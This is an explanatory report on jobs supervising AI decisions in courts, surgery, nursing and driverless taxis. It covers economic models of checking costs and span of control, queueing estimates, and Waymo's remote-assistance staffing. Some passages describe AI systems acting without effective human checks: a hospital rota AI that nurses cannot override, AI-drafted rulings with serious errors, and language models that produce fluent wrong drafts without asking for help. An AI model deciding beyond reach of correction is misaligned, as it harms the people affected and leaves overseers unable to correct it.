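# Jobs supervising AI decisions in courts, surgery and other high-stakes settings

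## What supervising an AI decision means as a job

Supervising an AI decision as a job means being paid to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system has decided or recommended. The supervisor may be a judge reading a ruling that software drafted, a surgeon watching a robot cut, a nurse correcting computer-written orders, or an employee at a distant desk who steps in when a driverless taxi breaks down. All of them count as supervisors here, whatever their title. The work exists because AI systems make mistakes, because a mistake in a court or a hospital can take away someone's liberty or harm their health, and because the law usually requires a person to answer for the outcome. Many of the people doing this work had the same job before the AI arrived, so not all of it amounts to new jobs.

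### A ruling and an operation

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand. According to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), the tool runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys, the staff lawyers who study the papers in a case and brief the judge, use it for legal research, to summarise motions and to help draft tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is a proposed decision that a California judge gives the parties before a hearing so they can argue against it.

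The judge sees a memo or a draft and may change any of it. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, told KFI AM 640 (*L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, 2026) that users can trace the material to particular sources and verify it themselves. In the company's announcement, the court's presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, said that "judges make the final decisions".

Judges are also responsible for their rulings, though they rarely have to pay damages. A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge for allegedly handing an entire ruling over to AI. Federal judge Gloria Navarro held that judicial immunity blocked the suit, according to Tom's Hardware's August 2026 article *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. She did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether a judge may do so. The US Senate has, however, investigated federal judges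 in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors, CalMatters noted.

The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that its pilot tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided and that real use is months or years away, although the contract allows testing on live cases. In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), Lawrence Riff, who supervises the court's civil division, said fears that judges are using generative AI to draft orders are misplaced. His statement is slightly at odds with the court executive's account of help with tentative rulings, but both are probably right if the drafts so far concern only old motions.

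In the operating room, the supervisor has minutes to oversee a machine as it cuts tissue. Aquablation is a treatment for an enlarged prostate in which a robot steers a high-pressure jet of salt water. *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care* (Rahman, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. With the patient under general anaesthesia, an ultrasound probe gives a live picture of the prostate. The surgeon enters its dimensions, marks out the tissue to remove and presses a foot pedal. The console then controls the flow, rotation and sweep of the jet until it has cut to the planned contour, usually in under ten minutes. The surgeon watches the ultrasound the whole time and can pause the machine, change its settings or abort the treatment.

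A newer version of the robot, HYDROS, adds AI to the planning. According to Innolitics, a firm that republishes US device-clearance summaries, the software supplies the position of the nozzle, the boundary of the prostate and four landmarks (the start of treatment, the bladder neck, the middle of the prostate and the end of treatment). The surgeon can move the landmarks. This is an *override*, in which a supervisor replaces the AI's decision or recommendation with their own. Aborting the cut is a cruder power because it stops the machine's action without replacing it. US federal rules in eCFR's *Fluid jet system for prostate tissue removal* require physician training to cover how to override or stop the cutting.

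Surgical robots differ in their *level of autonomy*, which ranges from full human control to no human control. Aquablation falls somewhere in the middle because a person settles the plan and the machine carries it out. That person is still a fully qualified specialist. In July, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an updated HYDROS with more automated features. In a summary included with the letter from the FDA (2026), the manufacturer described the intended user as a urologist who works with operating-room staff, knows the conventional operations and can manage their complications.

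A surgeon is responsible for the patient but can judge only what the instruments show. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News, described two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in which the surgeon used an AI-assisted navigation display. Both patients allege in lawsuits that the system's AI contributed to their injuries, and one alleges that it misdirected the surgeon. The device's owner denies any causal link, and Reuters could not verify the claims. Even unproven, the claims point to a limit on supervision, because a surgeon who relies on a screen to locate an instrument inside a patient's head may have no second view to check it against.

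### Recommending and deciding

Whether an AI system *recommends* or *decides* depends on what happens if the person supervising it does nothing. It recommends if its output then has no effect, and decides if the output takes effect anyway.

Arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, is a clear example of recommending. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the steps. Both sides in a construction dispute must agree to use the tool. They submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the software has summarised them accurately. The software then drafts a proposed award with citations to the record, and a specially trained human arbitrator reviews it, revises it as needed and issues it. If the arbitrator does nothing, there is no award. *The AI Arbitrator*, a guide from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, adds that the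 arbitrator signs the award and remains responsible for it. The parties also do some of the checking, but the tool's operator does not pay them for it, so they are not supervisors in the sense used here.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes an AI that decides a hospital's rota. The software sets how many nurses work each shift and which ones, and its rota stands if nobody acts. Susan, a nurse who is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, spends a week failing to find anyone on the staff who can override it. The system has no working supervisor, or at least none that the nurses it schedules can reach.

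A single machine can both recommend and act. The HYDROS robot recommends landmarks, and once the surgeon presses the pedal, it keeps cutting until it finishes or someone stops it.

A judge may also come to treat an AI recommendation as the decision. KFI AM 640 reported that Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, worries that AI drafts could sway judges before they have done their own analysis, and that he compared these drafts with those written by human clerks. A judge who spoke anonymously to CalMatters feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Researchers use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Hochman is worried about an earlier stage, before the judge has gathered any other evidence.

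### The forms of supervision

Supervisors do their work in several ways, which differ in what reaches the person and when.

| Form | What the supervisor receives | What the supervisor does | What the supervisor produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before action | An AI draft or recommendation that has no effect yet | Checks it against the case, then approves, corrects or rejects it | An authorised decision |
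| Review after action | A decision already in effect, in every case or in a sample | Checks it against the record | A confirmation, correction or reversal |
| Exception handling | Only the cases that the AI system refers | Resolves each one | A human decision in those cases |
| System-level auditing | Test results, logs and error figures covering many decisions | Measures how well the whole system works, and for whom | A report on whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the system |

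The arbitrator reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it, and the Los Angeles judges will do the same if their tool goes into live use. The main burden is verification, which takes skilled time and delays the decision. Traceable sources reduce this burden for some errors but barely reduce it for others. A research attorney can confirm within minutes that a cited case exists, but discovering that the draft omitted a contrary case may take nearly as long as doing the research from scratch.

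Handling only the exceptions takes far fewer hours, but the human sees only the cases the system flags. The Economist's *Despite job loss fears, AI is creating high-value roles* gives the example of Waymo's robotaxis, which drive themselves but may break down with passengers locked inside. A remote troubleshooter then has to understand the technology and calm the passengers. This arrangement works for obvious faults, but the troubleshooter won't learn of an error that the system doesn't detect.

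An audit can catch problems that reviewers of single cases miss, such as a system failing one group of people more often than another, but it doesn't help people whose cases have already gone wrong. The Los Angeles court plans to evaluate its tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, though its officials did not tell CalMatters how they will measure those standards.

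The surgeon's job at the waterjet console only partly fits the table. Approving the cutting plan is review before action, but the surgeon also watches the cut with a finger near the stop control. That is a check during the action, and it occupies the surgeon for as long as the machine runs.

The form of supervision an organisation picks greatly affects how much labour it needs. In an invented example, an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year, a person needs six minutes to check one, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. Checking every decision before it takes effect needs 10,000 hours, or about 5.6 *full-time equivalents* (total hours divided by the hours one full-time employee works). Checking a 5% sample afterwards needs about 0.3. If the system instead refers 2% of its cases to a person and each takes half an hour, the figure is about 0.6. The *staffing ratio*, which is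 the number of AI systems, or of AI decisions in a given period, per supervisor, therefore ranges from 18,000 to 360,000 decisions a year on the same workload. Economists who model firms use a related term, *span of control*, for the number of workers per expert who handles their hard cases.

### Supervisory work before AI

The job of supervising automated systems is older than AI. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing that were experimenting with generative AI. They found workers moving from carrying out tasks to overseeing them, a pattern they trace back to the early autopilots of the 1950s. Pilots, power-station operators and factory technicians all do this kind of supervision. When computer-controlled milling machines arrived, machinists stopped working the mill by hand and began overseeing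 a mill that followed a program. Some customer service staff are now moving from talking to customers to watching a bot do it.

The older jobs vary widely in quality. Armstrong and Shah describe operators in nuclear power and aerospace as well paid, with interesting if intense work, while people who mind automated factory equipment often earn less and employers struggle to fill those jobs. They see a similar divide emerging in work with generative AI, between tedious review of machine-written content and skilled troubleshooting. Their evidence comes from interviews at large firms in the early stages of adoption, so it is good evidence for the direction of change but of little use for estimating how many people it will affect.

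In the precedents, the occupation often survived. Pilots and machinists kept their occupations but spent their working hours differently, and neither case required a separate profession of autopilot or mill supervisor. The change carried a risk of *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the task.

### New jobs and new duties

When an organisation adds supervision of AI decisions, the work may become a new occupation with its own title, training and labour market. It may instead be a new post within an existing occupation, such as an extra pharmacist hired to check AI-written prescriptions, or a new duty for someone already employed, such as a judge or surgeon. A count of "AI jobs" can easily combine all three, and the total then means very little.

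Three things distinguish a new occupation, a new post and a new duty: whether the employer hired someone it would not otherwise have employed, what the job title is and whether other employers use it too, and what share of paid time goes on supervision. A new hire with a new title who supervises for most of the week belongs to a new occupation. A new hire with an old title, such as pharmacist or research attorney, fills a new post in an old occupation. Without a new hire there is only a new duty, however much of the week it takes up. "Most of the week" can mean more than half of paid time, which is an arbitrary but usable threshold.

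By this test the Los Angeles judges have a new duty. Klapper even presented the tool as an alternative to hiring, telling CalMatters that recruiting more people would not keep pace with the courts' workload and that every judge and staff attorney should have an AI clerk instead. The urologist also has a new duty, because the operation needed a urologist anyway. So does the arbitrator, because parties who turn down the AI tool get a human arbitrator as usual.

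Susan the nurse is a difficult case because supervising AI takes up her time, but the hospital hired no one to do it. She checks AI chart summaries and AI-generated orders for errors and suggests corrections, and much of her work is now fixing outputs on a screen. If ten nurses each spend four hours a week this way, the hospital is using about one full-time equivalent of supervision. That supervision becomes a job only if the hospital hires someone to do the nursing that those forty hours displaced.

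Some roles employers now advertise do better. The Economist cites a research group, led by the network-equipment maker Cisco, that examined 50 information-technology jobs across rich countries and found AI risk-and-governance specialists growing fastest. These specialists typically make sure that AI agents do not leak data or crash a company's operations, which is close to system-level auditing. The role has its own title and real vacancies, although its fast growth may be from a small base. The robotaxi troubleshooter could pass on all three counts, but because robotaxis replace drivers, the new occupation may come with fewer jobs overall. The same article mentions experts who earn an average of $90 an hour helping to train AI models. Their work is new, but it is not supervision because they do not check the decisions of systems in use.

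Other roles are so far proposals. In *What is the future of work?*, written for the World Economic Forum, Ono, who runs a company, suggests an "AI work architect", who decides what to delegate to AI and where a person must approve, and an "AI steward", who accepts, modifies, rejects, stops or escalates what the AI produces. Ono says either may become a dedicated role or part of an existing job. That uncertainty makes these jobs hard to count.

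The first question is how many new jobs supervision could create, not counting new duties added to existing jobs. The second is which skills supervisors need to recognise a bad ruling or surgical plan that they didn't produce. The third is which institutions the work requires, from training bodies to regulators and courts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a *high-risk AI system* belongs to a legal category that carries duties including human oversight, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a court or a hospital.

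## Why automating decisions creates checking work

When an AI system takes over a decision, someone may still have to check whether it got the decision right. Economists have built several models of this shift from deciding to checking. In most of them, as AI lowers the cost of making decisions, people who can judge hard cases become more valuable, at least until AI can judge those cases too. The models are theoretical, and their numbers are only illustrative. Each also rests on an assumption that may not hold in a particular court or hospital.

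### Old tasks and new tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks. A research attorney reads motions, looks up earlier cases, writes memos and briefs the judge, and software can take over one of these tasks but not the others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a theory of automation on this view of work. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it, which is called the displacement effect. New tasks that people do better than machines also appear and increase the demand for workers, which is called the reinstatement effect. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect happens faster, as Catalini, Hui and Wu explain in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026).

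New tasks have often appeared in the past. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) tracks eight decades of new job titles in the United States and links them to census records and patents. It finds that about 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Inventions that extended what people in an occupation could do led to more new work.

New work also tends to pay well. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), found that younger and more educated people do a disproportionate share of new work, and that it pays a premium that lasts beyond their entry into it. According to a summary from MIT, the premium for technology-linked new work is four times that for other new work, such as conference planning, which became a job title in 1990. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, a digest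 from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the premium fades as more people acquire the skill. If supervising AI follows the same course, the first supervisors will earn more than later ones.

The 60% figure built up over 78 years, so it is of little use for predicting the next ten. It is also based on job titles. In the follow-up, NBER explains, work is new when its title first appears in the Census Bureau's list of occupations. "AI risk specialist" could be added one day, but this measure would miss the new work of a judge who spends part of the week correcting AI drafts, because "judge" is already on the list.

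### What a check costs

Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory leaves open which new tasks will appear. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will be prominent among them, because computing power makes decisions cheaper much faster than anything makes them cheaper to verify. Their model compares two costs for every task. The first is the cost to automate:

c_A = H / [K × (A + P)]

H stands for how much someone must measure to do the task correctly, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for private data, such as a firm's own records. More computing power or data lowers c_A, the cost of automating the task. Automation pays once c_A falls below w, the wage of a person who could do the task.

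The second is the cost to verify:

c_H = w(S) × t / S

S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the wage for that experience, and t is the time until it becomes clear whether the decision was right. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an experienced checker can foresee some outcomes without waiting for them. The verification budget, B, is the most the organisation will pay to check the task.

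Comparing c_A with w, and c_H with B, sorts all tasks into four zones.

| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than a person** | Safe industrial zone: AI decides and a person can afford to check | Runaway risk zone: AI decides and nobody can afford to check properly |
| **AI costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and others cannot affordably check it |

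Jobs supervising AI decisions belong in the safe industrial zone. The runaway risk zone has just as much AI, but it has either no supervisors or only ones who cannot do the job.

Suppose a newly qualified checker has S = 1 and earns $60 an hour, while an experienced one has S = 4 and earns $120. An AI system writes a prescription, and half an hour with the patient's records will settle whether it clashes with another medicine. Verification costs $60 × 0.5 / 1 = $30 with the new checker and $120 × 0.5 / 4 = $15 with the experienced one. If the hospital will pay up to $40, it can use either.

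Now suppose the AI plans a hip replacement, and the plan succeeds if the joint is still sound in five years. At 1,800 working hours a year, t is 9,000 hours, and verification by the experienced checker costs $120 × 9,000 / 4 = $270,000. The budget is $5,000, so the plan falls into the runaway risk zone. More experience would not be enough to change this, because S would have to exceed 216 at the same wage. But if a scan one month after the operation reliably predicted how the joint would last, t would fall to 150 hours and the cost to $4,500, which is within the budget.

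Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait in the $270,000 because the checker remains answerable for the outcome until it is known, however short the inspection. Nobody would actually charge that much. A surgeon could read the plan in an hour for $120, and a hospital might pay for that, but the hour would only establish that the plan looks sensible. The formula therefore works better for ranking tasks than for pricing them. It explains why a court can easily check that a cited case exists but struggles to check whether a bail decision was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can never learn whether that person would have come back to court.

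Experience can also make checking more expensive. If the experienced checker's wage rose to $300 an hour, the prescription check would cost $37.50, more than the new checker's $30, even though the experienced checker is faster. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease" and expect it wherever experts' pay rises faster than their speed. They expect employers to keep hiring experts where failure is expensive for the employer, as in healthcare, finance and defence, but to have them check only samples as the number of AI decisions grows.

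The core model takes wages and budgets as given. It leaves out how a shortage of checkers would raise their pay or draw more people into the work, so it can be used to identify which decisions an organisation could afford to check, but not to predict how many checkers there will be.

### Workers who ask and experts who answer

The number of experts an organisation needs depends on how often other people or machines get stuck. The economist Luis Garicano published the standard model of this in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) uses a version in which each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1 and each person has a knowledge level, z, on the same scale. Someone with z = 0.8 can solve 80% of problems. Nobody can tell beforehand how hard a problem is, so a worker tries it first and asks an expert only after failing. This spares the experts from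 routine work. Alfred Sloan of General Motors said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Each question takes h units of the expert's time, where one unit is the time a worker spends on one problem. An expert who is fully busy can support n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1

With h = 0.5 and z = 0.8, the span of control, n, is 10. If the workers can solve 90% of problems (z = 0.9), n is 20. The span grows quickly as the people or machines being supervised get better.

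Ide and Talamàs then add autonomous AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge and can both do a worker's job and answer questions. Their effect on people depends on that level. If it is about the same as the workers' was, the agents take over routine work cheaply, expert help becomes scarcer, and the best of the former workers become experts. If it matches the experts', the agents answer questions cheaply, and the least knowledgeable of the former experts go back to routine work. In the paper's illustrations, h is 0.5 and the AI's knowledge is either 0.425 or 0.85, so a human expert could support about 3.5 AI workers in the first case and about 13 in the second.

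When the AI may only advise, people keep the routine work. The least knowledgeable workers gain the most, because they get cheap help and the AI does not compete for their jobs. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because some computing power goes unused. A court that lets AI recommend but not decide is roughly in this position. Limiting AI to advice protects the people who do the routine work, but it does not obviously create jobs for experts, since the AI competes with them as an adviser.

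These results depend on the assumption that there is always more work than people and machines can do, so everyone has a job. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where computing power outstrips the available work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in the problems it cannot solve.

A more important assumption for supervision is that workers in this model know when they have failed at a problem and ask for help. That fits a stranded robotaxi, but a language model may misread a statute and write a fluent draft anyway, without asking anyone for help.

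In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), machines try every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a person. A better AI can then make human time more valuable even though fewer problems need a person. Suppose that out of 100 cases the AI solves 80 and refers 20. The human can solve 8 of those 20, a success rate of 40%, and nobody can solve the other 12. Now suppose a better AI also solves 10 of those 12 and 2 of the human's 8. It refers only 8 cases and the human solves 6 of them, so the success rate rises to 75% and an hour of human time achieves almost twice as much.

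The gain depends on the human and the AI being unable to combine their partial knowledge. If they could already solve those 10 hopeless cases together, the better AI would only take away cases in which the human was useful, and wages would fall. Even when there is a gain, it raises the value of each hour of the expert's work, not the number of hours. A hospital with a fixed number of patients would refer 8 cases per 100 to the expert instead of 20, so it would need less of the expert's time but pay a higher rate for it.

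### Why the span of control narrows and then widens

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm with junior workers, senior experts and a language model that does not detect its own mistakes. Only someone who knows the subject can recognise these mistakes, so the firm requires a person to check everything the AI produces.

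In the simplest arrangement, the AI does the easiest share of tasks, r, and the workers check them and do the rest. The firm then needs

workers = (1 − r) + r × (checking time + error rate × time to redo a task)

experts = (1 − x) × time per consultation

where x is the share of problems a worker can solve alone. Times are fractions of what a person needs to do one task by hand. A worker cannot check what they could not have done, so x must be at least as large as r. The firm chooses x to keep its wage bill as low as possible, since more knowledgeable workers cost more but ask fewer questions.

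The table shows this calculation for a firm that had 100 workers before AI. It uses the wages and times from one of the paper's illustrations (0.4 for a check, 0.8 for redoing a task and 0.5 for a consultation) and an assumed error rate of 10%.

| Share of tasks the AI does | Share of problems a worker can solve | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 100 | 29.7 | 3.37 |
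| 40% | 51% | 79.2 | 24.4 | 3.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 58.4 | 10.0 | 5.84 |

At first the AI removes workers' tasks faster than it removes the hard questions they bring to experts, so there are fewer workers for each expert. Later the firm has to hire workers who know enough to check difficult output. They seldom need help, so the number of experts falls sharply. If the AI is both very capable and very reliable, the firm has no separate experts, only workers who know everything the experts did.

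A firm can cut expert jobs even while its span of control is still narrowing. In the table, it sheds about 18% of its experts during that period. Xu and colleagues say that demand for senior staff may hold steady or even rise in the early stages, depending on how the firm uses AI and what its experts spend their time on.

The number of experts can rise if the AI helps workers with problems beyond their own knowledge and the experts check the results. The firm then hires less knowledgeable workers, who bring more problems to the experts. Suppose a consultation takes 0.8 times as long as a task, a check takes 0.3 times as long, and the error rate is again 10%. With the same wages, the firm needs 28 experts per 100 workers before AI. It needs 30.7 when the AI can help with 40% of the problems that workers cannot solve, and 27.7 when it can help with 90%. If a consultation takes only 0.5 times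 as long as a task, the number of experts falls from the start. By these formulas, early AI creates expert work mainly where consulting an expert was already slow.

Xu and colleagues compare their results with two studies of employment. Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9–10% within six quarters and left senior employment largely unchanged. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that senior staff kept their jobs because somebody had to check the AI. The loss of junior posts could also leave fewer people to become experts later.

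The model also holds the firm's output fixed, but organisations may make more decisions when they get cheaper. If a better AI halves the share of cases that go to an expert and the organisation takes on three times as many cases, the experts have 50% more work. A software company could plausibly grow like that, but a bail court could not, because the number of hearings depends mainly on how many people the police arrest.

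### Skipped checks and automated judgment

Xu and colleagues assume that the firm checks everything because a mistake can cost far more than the task is worth. If firms didn't check everything, much of the demand for checking could vanish. Suppose one AI decision in 100 is wrong, each error does $10,000 of harm, and a $30 check catches every error. Skipping the check causes an average of $100 of harm per decision, so the check is worth well over its price. But an employer who bears only a fifth of the harm loses $20 on average by skipping the check and saves $30, so it has a reason to skip. An employer who bears half of the harm would lose $50 on average, so it pays for the check.

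Catalini and colleagues expect too little checking when employers are free to choose, because the employer pays the full cost of a check while patients, defendants and other organisations share the benefit. Liability and compulsory insurance can increase spending on checks by making employers pay for more of the harm. Without these measures, cheaper AI may lead to a great many unsupervised decisions and hardly any new jobs.

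Better AI weakens the case for checking even when the employer bears all the harm. At an error rate of one in 100, the $30 check costs $3,000 for each error it catches. At one in 1,000, it costs $30,000, which is three times the harm it prevents, so a sensible employer would stop checking every decision and check only the riskiest. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

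Checking can also help train the AI that replaces the checker. When a lawyer corrects an AI draft, the next version can learn from the correction. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert gains little by refusing to take part, because someone with similar experience will accept the pay. Once a check becomes a routine test, such as a program that looks up every cited case, it no longer needs human judgment, and in their model it counts as ordinary work that a machine can do. Organisations may also use one AI to check another, though both may miss the same errors.

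The prediction that expert checkers will be scarce and well paid therefore depends on there always being work that only experienced people can judge. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect the amount of such work to shrink, but nobody knows how fast.

Organisations can have other reasons to keep a person in charge. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Athey and co-authors, who showed that employees may stop gathering information when they know that an AI will usually make the decision. An employer can then do better by leaving the decision with a person, even if the AI predicts better. The law may also require a person. A hospital might have to keep a clinician to approve each prescription long after software had become better at spotting errors, and the clinician's job would then be more about answering for the decision than checking it.

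## How many AI systems one person can supervise

The number of AI systems one person can supervise depends on how often the systems need help, how long each case takes and how long a case can wait. Economists' models of checking mostly leave out waiting. Driverless taxis are the best-measured example, because thousands of them already share a small pool of human helpers and some of the figures are public.

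### From decisions to staff

Suppose an AI system makes D decisions a year and people review a share r of them. If each review takes t hours, the work comes to D × r × t hours. A full-time employee works h hours a year after holidays and sick leave, but spends only a share u of them reviewing. The rest goes on breaks, training, meetings and waiting for the next case. Dividing the work by the hours one person can give it yields F, the number of full-time equivalents:

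F = (D × r × t) / (h × u)

An organisation that reviews one million decisions a year, at three minutes (0.05 hours) each, needs 50,000 hours of review. If each employee works 1,600 hours a year (h) and spends 80% of them reviewing (u), each supplies 1,280 hours. The organisation therefore needs about 39 full-time equivalents, or one for every 25,600 decisions. If people review only a tenth of the decisions, it needs about 4.

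The value of 0.8 for u is a reasonable assumption. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with a letter from the trucking company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). In that file, the shuttle company May Mobility describes shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes with 6 hours 55 minutes of active work. This means u can be at most 0.89, and any training or idle time would lower it further.

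Regulators can set r directly, as Utah does in phases for an AI that renews prescriptions. The right value of t is harder to determine. A manager can cut the staff from 39 to 13 by telling reviewers to spend one minute on each decision, but the formula doesn't account for any extra errors they then miss.

### Why some supervisors must be idle

The formula adds up hours over a year, so it works well for reviews that can wait until someone is free. It underestimates the staff needed for exception handling, because referrals arrive unevenly and some are urgent.

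Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the problem. Suppose referrals reach one supervisor at random moments and take three minutes on average, some much longer than others. If the supervisor is busy for a share b of the time on duty, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = t × b / (1 − b)

A supervisor who is busy half the time keeps people waiting three minutes on average. At 80% the wait is 12 minutes, and at 95% it is 57 minutes. The wait rises so steeply because a supervisor who is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a run of hard cases.

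If ten supervisors, each busy 80% of the time, share one queue instead of having separate ones, the average wait falls from 12 minutes to about 37 seconds, because all ten are unlikely to be held up at once. Large centres can therefore keep their staff busier than small ones can for the same delay.

That calculation assumes that one referral doesn't make another more likely. Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, dropped the assumption and modelled a remote support centre for driverless vehicles whose requests arrive in large batches. The method calculates the probability that requests exceed the centre's capacity and uses it to determine how many support agents are needed. If, for example, 100 three-minute requests arrive together, ten supervisors need half an hour to clear them. Starting on every request within three minutes would take 50 supervisors, most of whom would have nothing to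 do on an ordinary day.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. If a lockdown in a national emergency stopped the vehicles at once, they would send 147,000 requests, nearly eight for each operator.

### Fan-out

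Robotics researchers have a measure for the number of robots one person can handle, called *fan-out*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to correct it. A robot that runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 10, meaning one person can supervise ten such robots. The economists' span of control follows the same logic but replaces neglect time with the share of problems a worker cannot solve.

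Interaction time includes the time a person takes to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots supervising inspection drones, used preliminary trials to decide how many drones to give each person. Replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds. Taking manual control took about 33 seconds, plus 5 for the pilot to grasp the situation. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds on average, and half of these interactions were launches after charging that needed only a 5-second look. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot.

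Other measurements vary widely. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought the number depended heavily on the task.

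Fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise at once, is an average, and it is also an upper limit because a person who reaches it is never idle. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot arm needed rescuing while it learned tasks such as handling a test tube, and estimated that ten of these arms would occupy one operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper warns that these averages don't limit how many alarms can go off at once or how long an arm may wait for help.

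### Seventy agents for 3,000 taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026. Its fleet of 3,000 vehicles provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

With 70 agents on duty and 3,000 vehicles, there are about 43 vehicles for each agent. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 × 60 = 705,600 minutes a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. They spend less than that on active help, because those minutes include idle time and jobs such as checking whether a car is clean.

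Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes far more than 70 employees. A week has 168 hours, so if each person works 40, the job needs 70 × 168 / 40, or roughly 290 full-time equivalents. Allowing for holidays and illness, at 1,600 working hours a year, the figure is about 380. Waymo therefore has 43 vehicles for each agent on duty but only about 8 to 10 for each full-time equivalent, so using the 43 to predict jobs would underestimate them by a factor of four or five.

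Nobody watches the cars, so the 43 also isn't the number that each agent watches. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a pool of agents who receive requests from any car, spend seconds on each and return to the pool. The car may reject an agent's advice, and it often resolves the problem itself before an agent responds. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, including those parked or charging, so the number of moving cars per agent is smaller than 43.

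Waymo's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles. Waymo may well have hired more, though it told Markey that requests per mile have been falling and that staffing would follow the same trend.

Remote *driving* needs many more people, because the operator is busy for as long as the vehicle moves. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated replacing 250 truck drivers with 125 remote operators, one for every two trucks. Fewer operators were needed because they could drive one truck while another was between trips. The best ratio depended on how long a truck was allowed to wait for an operator.

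### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

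Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage between noon and 11 p.m., and they stopped 1,593 times, according to the news site The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported that each stop lasted at least two minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, although the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, found that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

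Yet the average workload was probably light. If all 7,000 signals had prompted a question during those eleven hours and 70 agents were on duty, each agent would have received about nine questions an hour, and Waymo's agents normally answer in seconds. The requests must have bunched together as evening fell, and blocked cars then created more work. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free certain cars first. An agent who treats each request as a separate case can't easily set that order.

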